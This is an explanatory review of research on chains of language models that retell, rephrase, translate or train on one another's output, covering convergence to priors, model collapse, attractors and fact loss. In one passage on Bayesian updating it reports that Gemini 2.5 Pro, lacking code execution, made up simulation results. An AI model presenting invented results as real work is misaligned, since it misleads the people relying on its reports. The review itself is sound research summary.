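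If all three sentences come from one speaker, A's share settles at 60 per cent, as the theorem predicts. If each sentence comes from a randomly chosen speaker and the grammars start out equally common, A's share rises to 98 per cent. With five sentences, it reaches 99.7 per cent even when the prior for A is 0.51.

This happens because the learners assume that a single grammar produced everything they hear. If a learner hears two A sentences and one B sentence, the evidence favours A by 19 to 1 (0.95/0.05), although the sentences favour it by only 2 to 1. A learner usually adopts whichever grammar is more common in their sample, so a majority tends to grow with each generation. In the three-sentence version, B takes over if less than about 44.65 per cent of the population starts with A, even though every learner considers A more probable before hearing any sentences.

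Several teachers can therefore prevent a return to the prior, but they preserve the early majority view rather than the truth. Smith's learners don't distinguish three people who agree from one person who repeats the same thing three times. He notes that learners who realised that speakers might use different grammars could behave differently, and perhaps restore the original result.

### Members with different expectations

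*When extremists win* (Navarro, Perfors and colleagues, 2018) showed that when a chain's members start with different expectations, the strongest expectations usually pull it away from the average. In one simulation, each learner heard ten sentences, estimated how often a grammatical rule applied and produced ten sentences for the next learner. Half of the learners weakly expected the rule to apply, in 67 per cent of sentences on average, and the other half strongly expected it to apply in only 9 per cent. The average expectation was 38 per cent, but the chain settled at 27 per cent.

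A short calculation gives the same figure. The strong learners' prior has the same effect as having heard eleven sentences, one of which followed the rule. After ten real sentences, the prior still supplies 11/21, or 52 per cent, of their estimate. The weak learners' prior is equivalent to only three sentences and supplies 3/13, or 23 per cent. Weighting the two groups' expectations, 9 and 67 per cent, by these shares gives (0.52 × 9 + 0.23 × 67)/(0.52 + 0.23), which is about 27 per cent. The weak learners ended up following the rule in 36 per cent of their sentences, far below their expectation, while the strong learners rose only from 9 to 17.5 per cent.

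Passing on more data makes the imbalance worse. With a hundred sentences per step, the same calculation gives 22 per cent, because the weak learners adapt almost completely to what they hear while the strong ones adapt slightly less. Even a very small strong group can have a large effect. In another simulation, 95 per cent of learners had no preference and 5 per cent were almost certain that the rule always applied, and almost 80 per cent of the sentences ended up following it. The average does not always shift, because two groups with equally strong preferences on opposite sides can cancel each other out.

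Members can also distort a chain by misjudging how much the others know. Navarro and colleagues imagine twelve jurors who have heard the same trial and each give the plaintiff a 60 per cent chance of being right. They vote in turn on a notepad, and each can read the previous vote from the marks it left on the page. If each juror treats that vote as separate evidence that is 90 per cent reliable, they count the trial twice, once from their own memory and once through the previous juror's vote. The plaintiff's long-run share of votes then rises to 67 per cent, and the most common result is a unanimous vote for the plaintiff.

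In one experiment, 196 people in the United States and 124 students in Sydney predicted who would win the 2016 Australian election. Participants also received a random recommendation, supposedly from a knowledgeable friend who had been drinking. Most of the Americans followed it. The Australians tended to name Malcolm Turnbull, leader of one of the two main parties, whatever the friend recommended. The researchers then assembled chains from these answers. In all-American chains, the most common answer was Gordon Brown, a retired British prime minister. Replacing 10 to 20 per cent of the members with Australians was enough to make Turnbull the most common answer. The stubborn members improved the result here because they knew more, but stubborn members who are wrong have the same influence on a chain.

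### Conditions for accumulating truth

A chain has to end up closer to the truth than its first member was if it is to do more than preserve its starting content. The first three conditions below are enough in the ideal case, provided no member has ruled out the truth beforehand. The last two matter when members pass information on imperfectly or judge the evidence differently.

1. New evidence enters along the way, and it depends on the facts rather than on earlier outputs. In a loop of language models, this could be a step that opens a source document, runs a test or takes a measurement. Rereading an earlier answer does not count. The evidence must also be able to tell the truth from its rivals: if every source contains the same error, the chain will learn the error.

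2. Members pass on the evidence itself or an accurate measure of its strength. One can check whether the next model receives the relevant passage, test result or probability, or only a conclusion.

3. Members do not count the same evidence twice. If five models have read one document, their agreement is not five separate confirmations of what it says, and the models need some way of knowing this.

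4. Checking recovers more than each handover loses. To measure the loss, one can run the loop without the check and see how far a single step moves the content towards the model's usual answer. Giving every model the exact original reduces this loss.

5. The members who are hardest to persuade are right more often than the others. One can record which models keep their answers after seeing a different one, and compare their accuracy with that of the models that change.

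## Do language models behave as iterated-learning theory predicts?

In theory, a chain settles on its members' prior only if they update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and then sample from the resulting posterior. Language models draw each word, or part of a word, at random from a set of probabilities, but this need not amount to sampling from a posterior, because a model that puts almost all its probability on one answer will give that answer nearly every time.

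Researchers have tested the theory on two kinds of chain. In one, the model stays the same and receives earlier output in its prompt. In the other, each model trains on the previous model's output.

### Chains that run through prompts

An early test used BERT, a model that Google trained to fill in missing words. Yamakoshi, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022), in *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains*, hid one randomly chosen word of a sentence, let BERT fill the gap, and repeated this many times. "Food was running short" could become "time was running short" and then "time was running out". The resulting sentences resembled BERT's training text in many ways; for example, the rankings of words by frequency correlated at 0.75. But the chains also produced odd sentences, such as "She grew up with three sisters and ten sisters", and some chains got stuck. Once "Papua New Guinea" had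 appeared, BERT was very unlikely to change any one of its three words. The researchers had to add a small chance of restarting from a blank sentence to free such chains.

In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) passed on numbers instead of sentences. They asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, how long a man of a given age would live. A computer drew a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan, and a new prompt asked about a man of that age. Other tasks covered film revenues and running times, the length of poems, the reigns of pharaohs and the baking times of cakes. For each task they ran 100 chains of twelve steps. GPT-4's most common answers matched those from earlier chains of people, though the researchers had to compare the results by eye because the human data were available only as graphs. GPT-4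 estimated the pharaohs' reigns more accurately than people, who overestimate them because they think of modern lifespans.

In a causal task, GPT-4 read how many of 16 DNA fragments had a gene switched on without a certain protein, and how many of 16 others had it on with the protein. It then estimated w₀, the strength of the background causes, and w₁, the strength of the protein. If the causes act independently, the gene is on in the presence of the protein with probability

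1 − (1 − w₀)(1 − w₁)

which is 0.79 when w₀ is 0.3 and w₁ is 0.7. The researchers generated the data for the next step from this formula, or from a similar one for proteins that switch a gene off. They started 25 chains from each of four pairs of strengths, and the answers settled after seven or eight steps.

They then checked whether the priors from these chains could predict a new set of GPT-4's causal judgements. For proteins that switch a gene on, the predictions correlated with the judgements at 0.86, compared with 0.85 for a flat prior, which treats all strengths as equally likely. For proteins that switch a gene off, the chain's prior had the higher correlation (0.79 against 0.72), but the flat prior had a slightly smaller typical error. So the chains may have measured something GPT-4 also uses elsewhere, but their advantage over the flat prior is small.

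In the coin task, GPT-4 saw the outcome of ten tosses and predicted the number of heads in another hundred. A computer then simulated ten tosses of a coin with that share of heads, and GPT-4 used those for its next prediction. The chains moved towards the extremes, until most predictions were almost all heads or almost all tails. Chains of people do the same, and Zhu and Griffiths concluded that GPT-4's prior matched the human one.

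### The false prior

Few people would say that most coins always land on the same side. In *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains*, Cui and Yu (2025) offer an explanation that needs no such belief. Suppose that a model simply repeats the proportion it has seen, so that seven heads in ten tosses become 70 in a hundred. Statisticians call this the maximum likelihood estimate, because it is the value that makes the observed tosses most probable. If ωₙ is the number of heads at step n, the next number follows a binomial distribution:

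ωₙ₊₁ ~ Binomial(10, ωₙ/10)

After ten tails, the model predicts no heads, so the next ten simulated tosses are also tails, and the chain can never leave this state. The same happens after ten heads. These two outcomes are called absorbing states, and the chain will eventually reach one of them from any other number of heads. After nine heads, for example, the next ten tosses are all heads with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent.

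The starting number of heads determines how likely each outcome is. The expected number of heads at the next step is 10 × ωₙ/10 = ωₙ. A random quantity whose expected next value equals its present value is called a martingale. If the chain starts with three heads, the expected number therefore stays at three at every later step. But the chain eventually settles at either ten heads, with some probability p, or zero. So 10p = 3 and p = 0.3, which means that about 30 of every hundred such chains will end at all heads and about 70 at all tails.

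The endpoints reflect only the starting value and the procedure, although they look like a prior with two peaks. Cui and Yu call this a false prior. The same effect would also explain the symmetry of GPT-4's results, because Zhu and Griffiths started their chains from coins with 30, 50 and 70 per cent heads. If they used these three starting values about equally often, a model that only repeats proportions would end at all heads in about half the chains.

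To detect a false prior, Cui and Yu start chains from different values and compare the endpoints. A chain of Bayesian samplers should reach the same distribution from every start. They tried six models, all from 2024, on the coin task:

| Model | Where the coin chains ended | Same from every start? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | All heads or all tails, in proportions set by the start | No |
| GPT-4o | Almost always all heads | Yes |
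| Gemma 2 2B | Almost always all tails | Yes |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Spread around half heads | Yes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Spread around half heads | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Mostly few heads | Yes |

GPT-4o also seems to have repeated proportions, except that it avoided predicting zero heads, even after ten tails. All heads was therefore the only absorbing state, and the chain ended there from every start. This shared endpoint does not show that GPT-4o expects coins always to land heads.

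When predicting a man's lifespan from his current age, all six models reached similar distributions from different starting points. The maximum likelihood estimate is that he will die at his current age, because a longer lifespan would make meeting him at exactly that age less probable. If a model answered this way, the ages would shrink toward zero over successive rounds. None of the models did, so their answers must have drawn on some knowledge of how long people live.

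Failing the test rules out a chain of Bayesian samplers, but passing it does not prove that the endpoint is the prior. The clerks who always chose the likelier spelling ended with an even split between Smith and Smyth from any start, although their prior for Smith was 0.8. The same problem affects some of Zhu and Griffiths's more speculative results. They gave GPT-4 a year for the arrival of human-level AI and asked when superhuman AI would follow. For the next round, they gave it a random year between 2024 and its prediction, and the chains settled on a median of 2042. A model that always answered "ten years later" would produce a similar figure from any start, even with no prior favouring that date. If its predictions average m years after 2024, the next ones average m/2 + 10 years after 2024, so m settles at 20 and the average prediction at 2044.

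Cui and Yu did not test the original GPT-4. They show that its coin results could arise without a two-peaked prior, but not whether it has one.

### Do the models' beliefs fit together?

A chain can reveal a model's prior only if the model has reasonably consistent beliefs. One way to test for this is to check whether its beliefs form a martingale, meaning that the expected future belief equals the present one. A Bayesian learner's beliefs have this property because if the learner could predict which way new evidence would move them, it should have moved them already.

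In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, each answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its own earlier answers in view. A model's own answers contain no new information about the question, so its probabilities for the options should, on average, stay the same. On a question from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, Llama's average probabilities shifted over about the first five answers and then levelled off. Most of this early drift disappeared when the researchers began the sequence with five answers they had obtained by asking the model separately.

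The sequences without such a beginning settled at a lower accuracy. Across CommonsenseQA, they were right 50 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent when Llama answered each question only once. Starting with the five separate answers brought accuracy back to 78 per cent. The instructions may have caused some of the loss, because they asked for a series of answers and included a sample series with varied letters, although Kim and colleagues believe that the models copied only its format. Either way, beliefs that have stopped drifting are not necessarily accurate. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that a steady average is not enough to show that a model updates coherently.

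A second study, *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026), checked the probabilities that three models gave for future events for Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss. For example, someone who gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.6 and no rain 0.5 should be willing to pay 1.10 for two bets that together always return exactly 1. When the researchers asked related questions in separate conversations, they found Dutch books in more than half the cases for almost every combination of model and type of error. Within a single conversation, the rate fell to 10 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in thirty for Gemma 4 31B.

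The difference matters for chains because many of them start a new conversation at each step. The theorem assumes that all members of a chain share one prior. Copies of one model are identical, but if their answers in separate conversations contradict one another, no single prior describes all the copies. Such a chain may still converge, but we cannot assume that it has converged to a shared prior.

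Filbry and colleagues also tested whether models apply Bayes' rule correctly. They invented eight types of protein and six experiments to tell them apart, and gave the models all the relevant probabilities. Without extended reasoning, the models' answers departed from the correct posterior after only a few experiments. Their final probability for the right protein was at least 30 percentage points lower than that of an ideal Bayesian that chose its own experiments. With extended reasoning, newer models came close to the exact posterior, and Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal. In a harder version with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation but made up the results. When it could run code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal.

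So the same model can do Bayesian inference poorly or very well, depending on how people run it. But for a chain to return to the prior, the model must also sample from the posterior it has calculated. A reasoning model that sees seven heads in ten tosses may well calculate 70 per cent and write "70" every time. Its chain would then end in one of the absorbing states, as GPT-4o-mini's did.

### Chains that run through training

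Developers often have a model generate examples, then train the next version on the best ones. In *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) applied iterated learning to this process and to chains of prompts. In their theory, each member of the chain chooses the most probable hypothesis instead of sampling one, and a filter removes hypotheses that fail at some task. They conclude that the chain eventually concentrates on a single hypothesis, a peak of the prior among those that pass the filter, so a small preference would grow into near certainty.

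This claim does not always hold. The clerks who chose the likelier spelling all settled on Smith when they misread one entry in four, but not when they misread one in ten. When the effect does occur, it can do harm if more than one option is good. Suppose a model gives one good writing style a probability of 0.45, another good style 0.40 and a bad style 0.15. A filter can remove the bad style, but repeated training may still eliminate the second good one. Ren and colleagues suggest stopping early or adding examples of whatever is at risk.

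They report that experiments with several models supported the theory. In the first experiment, each model saw which combinations of objects turned on a light, worked out a rule and produced new examples for the next model. The models received these examples in prompts, so the experiment does not show what happens when the model itself changes.

The best-known result on training is model collapse, a gradual loss of information in models that learn from earlier models' output (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*). Rare cases disappear first, and later the output narrows until it has little in common with the original data.

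In their simplest mathematical example, each generation learns the exact frequencies in a sample from the previous one. If a phrase occurs once in a thousand sentences and each generation sees a thousand sentences, the phrase has a 37 per cent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of vanishing at the first step, and once lost it never returns. Eventually only one kind of sentence remains, and each kind's chance of being the one that remains equals its share of the original data. This is the coin chain with many possible outcomes instead of two. The learners have no prior expectations, so this form of collapse is not convergence to a prior.

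Shumailov and colleagues also trained a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia articles, had it write continuations of them, trained the next model on those, and so on. They measured performance by perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts real text. The first model scored 34, and later models trained without any of the original articles scored 20 to 28 points worse. In one example, a ninth-generation model continued a passage about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Much of the text became more probable according to the first model, but some of it was so odd that the first model would never have produced it.

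When each new generation also trained on a random tenth of the original articles, performance declined only slightly. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) kept all the earlier data and added each generation's output to it, which prevents collapse, according to *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*. *How GPT-2 Gets More Politically Biased Over Time* reports that keeping earlier data also limited the growth of political bias in GPT-2, an older OpenAI model.

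The coin chain shows why accumulation helps. Suppose a chain starts from five heads in ten tosses, and each step adds ten new tosses to the earlier ones instead of replacing them. At step n, the new tosses make up 1/n of the total, so the variance they add shrinks in proportion to 1/n². The sum 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … is finite, about 0.64, so the variance of the share of heads never exceeds 0.64 × 0.25/10 = 0.016, which is a standard deviation of about 0.13. The share settles near a half instead of drifting to zero or one.

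*Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) interprets model collapse as content slowly adapting to the preferences of models rather than people. That may be true of real models, but the simplest example of collapse loses variety without any preferences, so showing that preferences play a part requires evidence about which content disappears and in what order.

### A test of the theory in language

*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* tries to provide this evidence. Guo, Wu and Yiu ran ten generations with two models from 2023, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. At each step, a model generated 50,000 passages, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on them. Every learner therefore began with the same expectations, as the theory requires. They derived five predictions and report that all five held in both models. For Llama 2 the main results were:

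| Prediction | Result by the tenth generation | Would other accounts of collapse predict it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rare constructions fade first, on a curve like the one found in people | The rarest quarter kept 32% of its variety, the most common 88% | The order, but not the curve |
| Irregular forms become regular ("wrung" becomes "wringed") | Regularity of English verbs rose from 0.62 to 0.87 | Yes |
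| Constructions that depend on context fade before basic sentence patterns | They lasted 4.2 generations on average, against 8.7 | Not the order |
| The link between form and meaning becomes more systematic, then less | The score rose from 0.41 to 0.47, then fell to 0.31 | No |
| Word use narrows | Vocabulary fell from 28,412 to 14,209 words | Yes |

The third prediction may largely repeat the first. Constructions that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions, tend to be rare, and frequency correlated with survival at 0.73 across all 50 constructions.

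The fourth is the critical one. The score measures whether sentences with similar meanings also have similar structures. According to the theory, learning pressure first makes a language more systematic, but without a need to communicate, the language then becomes too simple to express much. The early rise in the score might instead have come from removing noise in the original text. To rule this out, the researchers also started from artificial text that was already completely regular. The score still rose, but only from 0.52 to 0.54 before it fell to 0.33. That rise is small compared with the variation between repeated runs, whose scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.33 in the tenth generation of the main experiment.

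The results with filters give stronger support. One filter kept the 70 per cent of passages that did best on tests such as whether a reader could answer questions from them, and the score in the tenth generation was 0.48. Keeping a random 70 per cent gave a score of 0.33, about the same as with no filter. So selecting useful text preserved the structure, and the smaller amount of data does not explain the difference. A larger model judged the passages, but a judge from another model family gave nearly the same result.

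Natural and artificial text also ended with similar scores, 0.31 and 0.33, which suggests a common attractor. Guo and colleagues interpret the final state as the model's implicit prior. But they did not measure that prior beforehand, so their inference has the same weakness as Bartlett's explanation of why a drawing of an owl became a cat.

### Literal claim or analogy?

The claim that a chain of prompts converges to the model's prior can be taken literally. If every step uses the same model and instructions and sees only the previous output, the chain is a Markov chain, and one can test whether it reaches the same distribution from different starts. Whether that distribution is the prior needs a separate check. For lifespans, one could ask the model many times how long a randomly chosen man will live, without giving an age, and compare the answers with the chain's. Zhu and Griffiths's predictions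 of new causal judgements come closest to such a check, but the chain's prior predicted those judgements only slightly better than a flat prior did.

For chains that run through training, the link to iterated-learning theory is so far an analogy. Guo and colleagues call it an "empirically motivated structural correspondence" and say it is not a formal equivalence. The analogy is useful because it led them to test for a rise and fall that other accounts of collapse do not predict. It does not justify inferring a model's beliefs from the text a chain produces.

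Passing on more information at each step can change a chain's endpoint only if its models pick the most probable answer instead of sampling. Anyone who wants to improve a chain this way needs to know whether its models do this. To find out, they would run the chain from several starts and with different amounts of information, long enough that a slow chain is not mistaken for one with a different endpoint.

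## What happens when language models retell, rephrase or translate text in a chain?

Coins and lifespans suit a test of the theory because each answer is a single number. In a story many things can change at once, so researchers must decide which to track. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, tracked the kinds of detail that psychologists had already chosen. They gave an early version of ChatGPT the materials from five experiments in which people had retold stories or product reports, and checked whether the same kinds of detail survived as in the human retellings. In each chain the model summarised the original, then its first summary, then its second. Chains of three people are also standard in human studies, according to *From Storytelling to Facebook*.

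ChatGPT tended to retain the same kinds of detail as people had. In one story, a wife cooks for a dinner party, which fits a gender stereotype, and goes out for drinks with friends beforehand, which does not. ChatGPT retained details that fit the stereotype about 6 percentage points more often than details that did not. It also retained negative events 12 points more often than positive ones, social information 32 points more often than non-social information, and warnings of danger 52 points more often than other statements about a product. Some details were ambiguous, such as a man taking an old woman's bag, which could be help or robbery. The summaries mostly resolved these negatively.

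ChatGPT's results differed slightly from the human ones. ChatGPT favoured stereotypical details from the first step, whereas people favoured details that contradicted the stereotype in early retellings and stereotypical ones only later in the chain. ChatGPT also kept gossip better than other social information, while people kept both equally well.

Acerbi and Stubbersfield trace the model's preferences to its training text, which people with the same preferences wrote and passed on. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* also takes the match between the model's preferences and people's as a sign that biases found in the laboratory shape culture outside it. That is plausible for stereotypes, but the largest gap has a simpler explanation. The product statements were supposed to help a friend who wanted to buy something, such as running shoes. The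 friend most needs to know that a strap can sprain an ankle, so a sensible summary would keep that warning even without a bias towards threats.

The experiment is also limited because ChatGPT was instructed to shorten the story and allowed to omit information, so the chains mainly show what the model leaves out. Most of the change came in the first summary, and the next two changed little.

### Estimating where a chain is heading

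Perez and colleagues ran much longer chains, of fifty steps. They used six models from 2023 and 2024 and 20 starting texts, including scientific abstracts, news articles and social media comments. In each chain, the model had one of three tasks: to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, to write a new text inspired by it, or to continue it. They ran every combination of model, text and task five times, for a total of 1,800 chains. Software scored each text for toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, reading difficulty and length.

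One starting text was a furious comment to someone who had sneered at the writer's service in Vietnam. After GPT-3.5 had rephrased it fifty times, the message still ended a friendship, but it was calm and had lost the insults and quotations. A chain of texts inspired by the comment ended with advice on building authentic relationships, and a chain of continuations ended with a tender farewell to a friend who had died.

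To describe such changes in numbers, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line for each model, task and property. The line predicts a text's score after fifty steps from the score of the starting text:

final = I + s × initial

Here s is the slope of the line and I is the predicted final score of a text that starts at zero. If the next fifty steps work like the first fifty, one can put the final score back into the equation as a new starting score. After k blocks of fifty steps, the predicted score is

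l + sᵏ × (initial − l), where l = I/(1 − s)

When s is between −1 and 1, sᵏ shrinks towards zero as k grows, and the prediction approaches l, the attractor's position. The attractor's strength is 1 − s. A strength of 1 means the starting score doesn't affect the predicted result, while a strength of 0 means differences between starting texts persist in full.

Suppose that I is 0.4 and s is 0.2 for positivity, which runs from −1 to 1. The attractor is then at 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, with a strength of 0.8. A gloomy text that starts at −0.5 should reach 0.3 after 50 steps, 0.46 after 100 and 0.49 after 150. If every step had the same proportional effect, each would close about 3 per cent of the remaining distance to the attractor (0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 0.2), which is easy to overlook in a single step.

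### What makes the attraction stronger

Freer tasks had stronger attractors. Attractors were strongest when models continued a text, weaker when they took inspiration from it, and weakest when they rephrased it. These tasks differ in more than freedom, so Perez and colleagues also had one model, Llama 3 8B, write new texts with changes ranging from "very minor" to "radical". Attraction again grew with freedom, except for text length, which an instruction about the size of the changes may not constrain.

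Toxicity had the strongest attractors of the four properties and quickly fell to almost zero. Length tended to have the weakest. Texts became shorter on average with GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B but longer with GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral 8x7B. When two models took turns in one chain, the attractor often lay between those of the separate models. An attractor's position for one model is therefore a poor predictor of its position for another model, or even for a chain that alternates the first model with another.

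Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, strengthened attraction when Llama 3 8B rephrased texts or took inspiration from them, but not when it continued them. Perez and colleagues suggest that a higher temperature weakens the instruction's constraint on the output, which would matter less for continuation, an already open-ended task.

They also compared two models before and after the fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow instructions. The tuned versions were drawn towards shorter but more difficult texts, while the levels of toxicity and positivity they were drawn towards hardly changed. Tuning made the attraction stronger for toxicity and weaker for difficulty. Perez and colleagues propose that tuning strengthens attraction where people agree on what they want, as most do about toxicity, and weakens it where tastes differ. This is only a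 guess, because the comparison covered just two models and four properties.

In many cases, the texts after several steps differed measurably from the texts after one step, especially in tasks that gave the model more freedom. With one starting text, Mistral 7B wrote less toxic texts than Llama 3 8B at the first step, but by the ninth step Llama's were much less toxic. A developer who tested only single responses to find the less toxic model would have picked the wrong one for a long chain.

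### What the straight line misses

All 72 combinations of model, task and property had a slope between −1 and 1, so by this definition every one has an attractor. This is unsurprising, because the slope falls below 1 whenever the differences between starting texts shrink on average, even slightly, and almost any rewriting will shrink them. The attractors' estimated positions and strengths are more informative than their existence.

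The attractor's estimated position can also be misleading when scores gather around two values, as the positivity scores did with both Llama models. If half of all chains ended at 0.9 and the other half at −0.5, regardless of where they started, the fitted line would be flat at 0.2. The formula would then give an attractor of maximum strength at 0.2, even though no chain ended there.

A fitted line can also miss convergence that does happen. In the coin chains that merely repeat the proportion of heads they have seen, the expected number of heads never changes, so the line would have a slope of about 1 and a strength of about 0, even though every chain ends up stuck at all heads or all tails.

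The formula also assumes that models change model-written text in later steps the same way they change human-written text in the first steps. Perez and colleagues checked this by estimating the attractors from the first ten steps and comparing them with the texts after fifty. The scores had moved in the predicted direction, but the researchers judged the match by eye, so the result is better evidence for the direction of change than for the exact endpoint.

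Averages can also hide sudden breakdowns. In one chain, Mistral 7B was continuing a text about making Chinese chess accessible to disabled players. It wrote 12 hashtags at step 13 and 283 at step 14, and by step 45 the text consisted of hashtags with short descriptions. Perez and colleagues removed such hashtags before their main analysis and reported them separately.

Some chains never settle on one text. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase the result, and so on for 15 rounds. Across 1,000 English sentences, the models tended to alternate between two similar versions. GPT-4o-mini, for example, called the filibuster a "safeguard" against "dominating the minority", then a "protection" against "overpowering" it, and then went back to "safeguard" and "dominating".

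On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity between each version and the one two steps earlier averaged 0.60 for Llama 3 70B, 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.86 for Qwen2.5 7B. The better evidence of a cycle is that neighbouring paraphrases differed more than those two steps apart. High similarity alone does not prove a cycle, because a text that has stopped changing also resembles its earlier versions.

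These cycles do not require any memory of earlier versions. A model asked to reword a sentence has to change the current wording, and it usually produces the most likely alternative. When it then rewords that alternative, the most likely result is often the wording it just replaced. When the researchers also showed the model the previous version and required the new one to differ from both, the cycle lengthened to three steps.

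Wang and colleagues report the same pattern for other reversible tasks, including translation, where the similarity was 0.87. But a chain that translates back and forth between two languages alternates by design, so this value shows only that the text in each language became fairly stable.

In the main experiment, the researchers generated ten paraphrases at each round and passed on the most probable one, which encourages repetition. Choosing one of the ten at random weakened the cycles with little loss of meaning. Alternating between four models did not break the cycles, and raising the temperature broke them only once the text became nonsense.

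The convergence theorem excludes fixed cycles of this kind because their outcome depends on whether the chain stops after an odd or an even number of steps. The cycles may still be harmless for a reader, since models with stronger cycles tended to preserve the original meaning better. A chain can therefore lose varied wording and still keep its content.

### How facts disappear or change

Translation chains are a clearer test of whether content is preserved, since a good translation should keep every fact. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had models translate English texts of 100 to 200 words into another language and back, a hundred times. They used 150 texts each from book summaries, film scripts and news. To measure factual accuracy, they had another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, split each returned text into single statements and check them against the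 original.

In one news item, a lorry driver was fined after his load of slabs fell on a bend and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. Llama 3.1 8B repeatedly translated the item into Thai and back. After ten rounds, the story was that a bus had been fined $50,000 because a large rock had fallen from it. After a hundred, it was that a small car had received $50,000 in compensation for a collision with a rock, which had also caused an explosion. Each version reads like a news report, and a reader could not tell from the last one alone that it is false.

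The rate at which facts were lost depended heavily on the language. On the news articles, Llama lost facts about four and a half times as fast through Thai as through French, and Mistral 7B more than five times as fast. The individual estimates are rough, with standard errors of about half their size, but Thai was the worst language for both models on all three sets of texts. Mistral lost facts slightly faster through Vietnamese than through Chinese, even though Vietnamese uses the Latin alphabet, so it does not fit the contrast Mohamed and colleagues draw between Latin-alphabet languages and others. Distance from English and a lack of Vietnamese training text are likelier causes than the alphabet, but the two are hard to separate here.

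Mixing the models had no consistent effect. When each translation went to Llama or Mistral at random, the French chains were slightly less accurate than either model's alone. The Thai chains were better than Mistral's and worse than Llama's, as expected if a weaker translator did half the translations. Mohamed and colleagues also report that controlling the temperature and using a more restrictive prompt reduced the distortion but did not prevent it.

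The texts in these experiments became less accurate, but this does not show that they approached an attractor. The bus and the explosion may be specific to one chain. Testing whether Thai translation draws stories towards particular events would require chains that begin with different accidents.

The models discussed so far in this section date from 2024 or earlier. *Lost Before Translation* used a newer one, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash, and found a different kind of loss. The starting text was an invented 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate three libraries. It contained 26 details that the researchers could track, such as names, amounts, dates, quotations and expressions of doubt. The researchers told each copy of the model to share the important parts with the next AI agent. After a hundred steps, the texts were about 50 words long and kept an average of about nine details.

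Most of the loss occurred within the first 20 steps. The city's name was kept in every chain, but the dates were kept only 35 per cent of the time and the result of the council vote 30 per cent. Expressions of doubt and the claims of the people quoted typically disappeared after a single step. The study found that the model had deleted the missing details without replacing them.

The task probably explains much of why some chains delete facts and others alter them. A translator has to write something for every sentence, so a misunderstanding replaces the original fact with a different one. A model that passes on the important parts can leave out whatever seems minor or unclear. The newer model may also make fewer mistakes, but only a test of both models on both tasks could separate these explanations.

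Omission can distort a text even if every remaining statement is true. Another starting text set out three views on how organisations should manage personal data and stressed that each involved trade-offs. On average, fewer than one of the three views was still recognisable in the final text, and 41 per cent of the final texts no longer mentioned any trade-off. When a text gave several arguments about a political question, those that people find more persuasive were better preserved, whichever side they supported. Most of that advantage disappeared when each argument was passed along in a separate text. Length limits would explain this, since one argument can be cut to make room for another only when they share a text.

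The researchers then asked people to read either the originals or the final versions from the chains. Readers of the original library article answered 81 per cent of factual questions correctly, against 42 per cent for readers of the final version. Almost none of the second group could name the councilman who had opposed the plan, though they did notice that the article gave them less information. But with texts about artificial sweeteners, readers found the final versions more credible than the originals, by 0.6 points out of seven for a hesitant text and 0.9 for a very assertive one. So readers may notice that a text lacks information, but they can't tell how much it has changed from how credible it seems.

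### How much depends on the instruction

Another experiment in *Lost Before Translation* suggests that changing the instruction can matter more than the length of the chain. The researchers passed social media posts about a change of job along a chain, with each post written to express one emotion. After a hundred steps, 96 per cent of the anxious posts and 94 per cent of the angry ones still mainly expressed the original emotion, according to a model classifier. The researchers then told a model to share the last copy of each post with a human reader. After this step, only 27 per cent of the anxious posts and 59 per cent of the angry ones kept their emotion, and most of the others had become hopeful.

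Disgust had almost vanished before this last step, and 61 per cent of the disgusted posts had also turned hopeful. The classifier had only five emotion labels and no neutral option, so some of these posts may just have become bland. Even so, the sudden change in the anxious posts is hard to explain without the new instruction.

These results don't necessarily contradict ChatGPT's preference for negative events, because Acerbi and Stubbersfield counted which events it kept, while *Lost Before Translation* measured tone. A summary can mention every misfortune in a story and still end hopefully.

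*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) examines 576 simulations of social behaviour with language models and argues that many of them build the result into the instructions. One of its examples is a 2025 telephone game by Liu and colleagues, in which 15 agents were told to pass on a message "as accurately as possible". It reports that when the chain was rerun without this phrase, the messages lost their similarity to the original significantly faster. They did not differ significantly from those in a chain whose agents were told to be as inaccurate as possible.

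The first comparison shows convincingly that some of the accuracy in the original study came from asking the model to be accurate. The second comparison is weaker, because a difference that narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.079) does not show that an uninstructed model is as inaccurate as one told to get things wrong.

The critics conclude that the accurate chains were an artefact. That is a fair complaint about a study of how rumours spread among people, because people who pass on rumours aren't told to be accurate. But anyone who builds a chain of models has to write some instruction, and needs to know its effect. The same applies to Perez and colleagues' instruction to preserve the meaning. It makes their rephrasing chains a test of how well models keep meaning when asked to, and probably a favourable one.

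*The PIMMUR Principles* also criticises Perez and colleagues because their models do not retell from memory. This weakens any comparison with Bartlett's participants, but it matters less for a comparison with websites that reword one another's articles.

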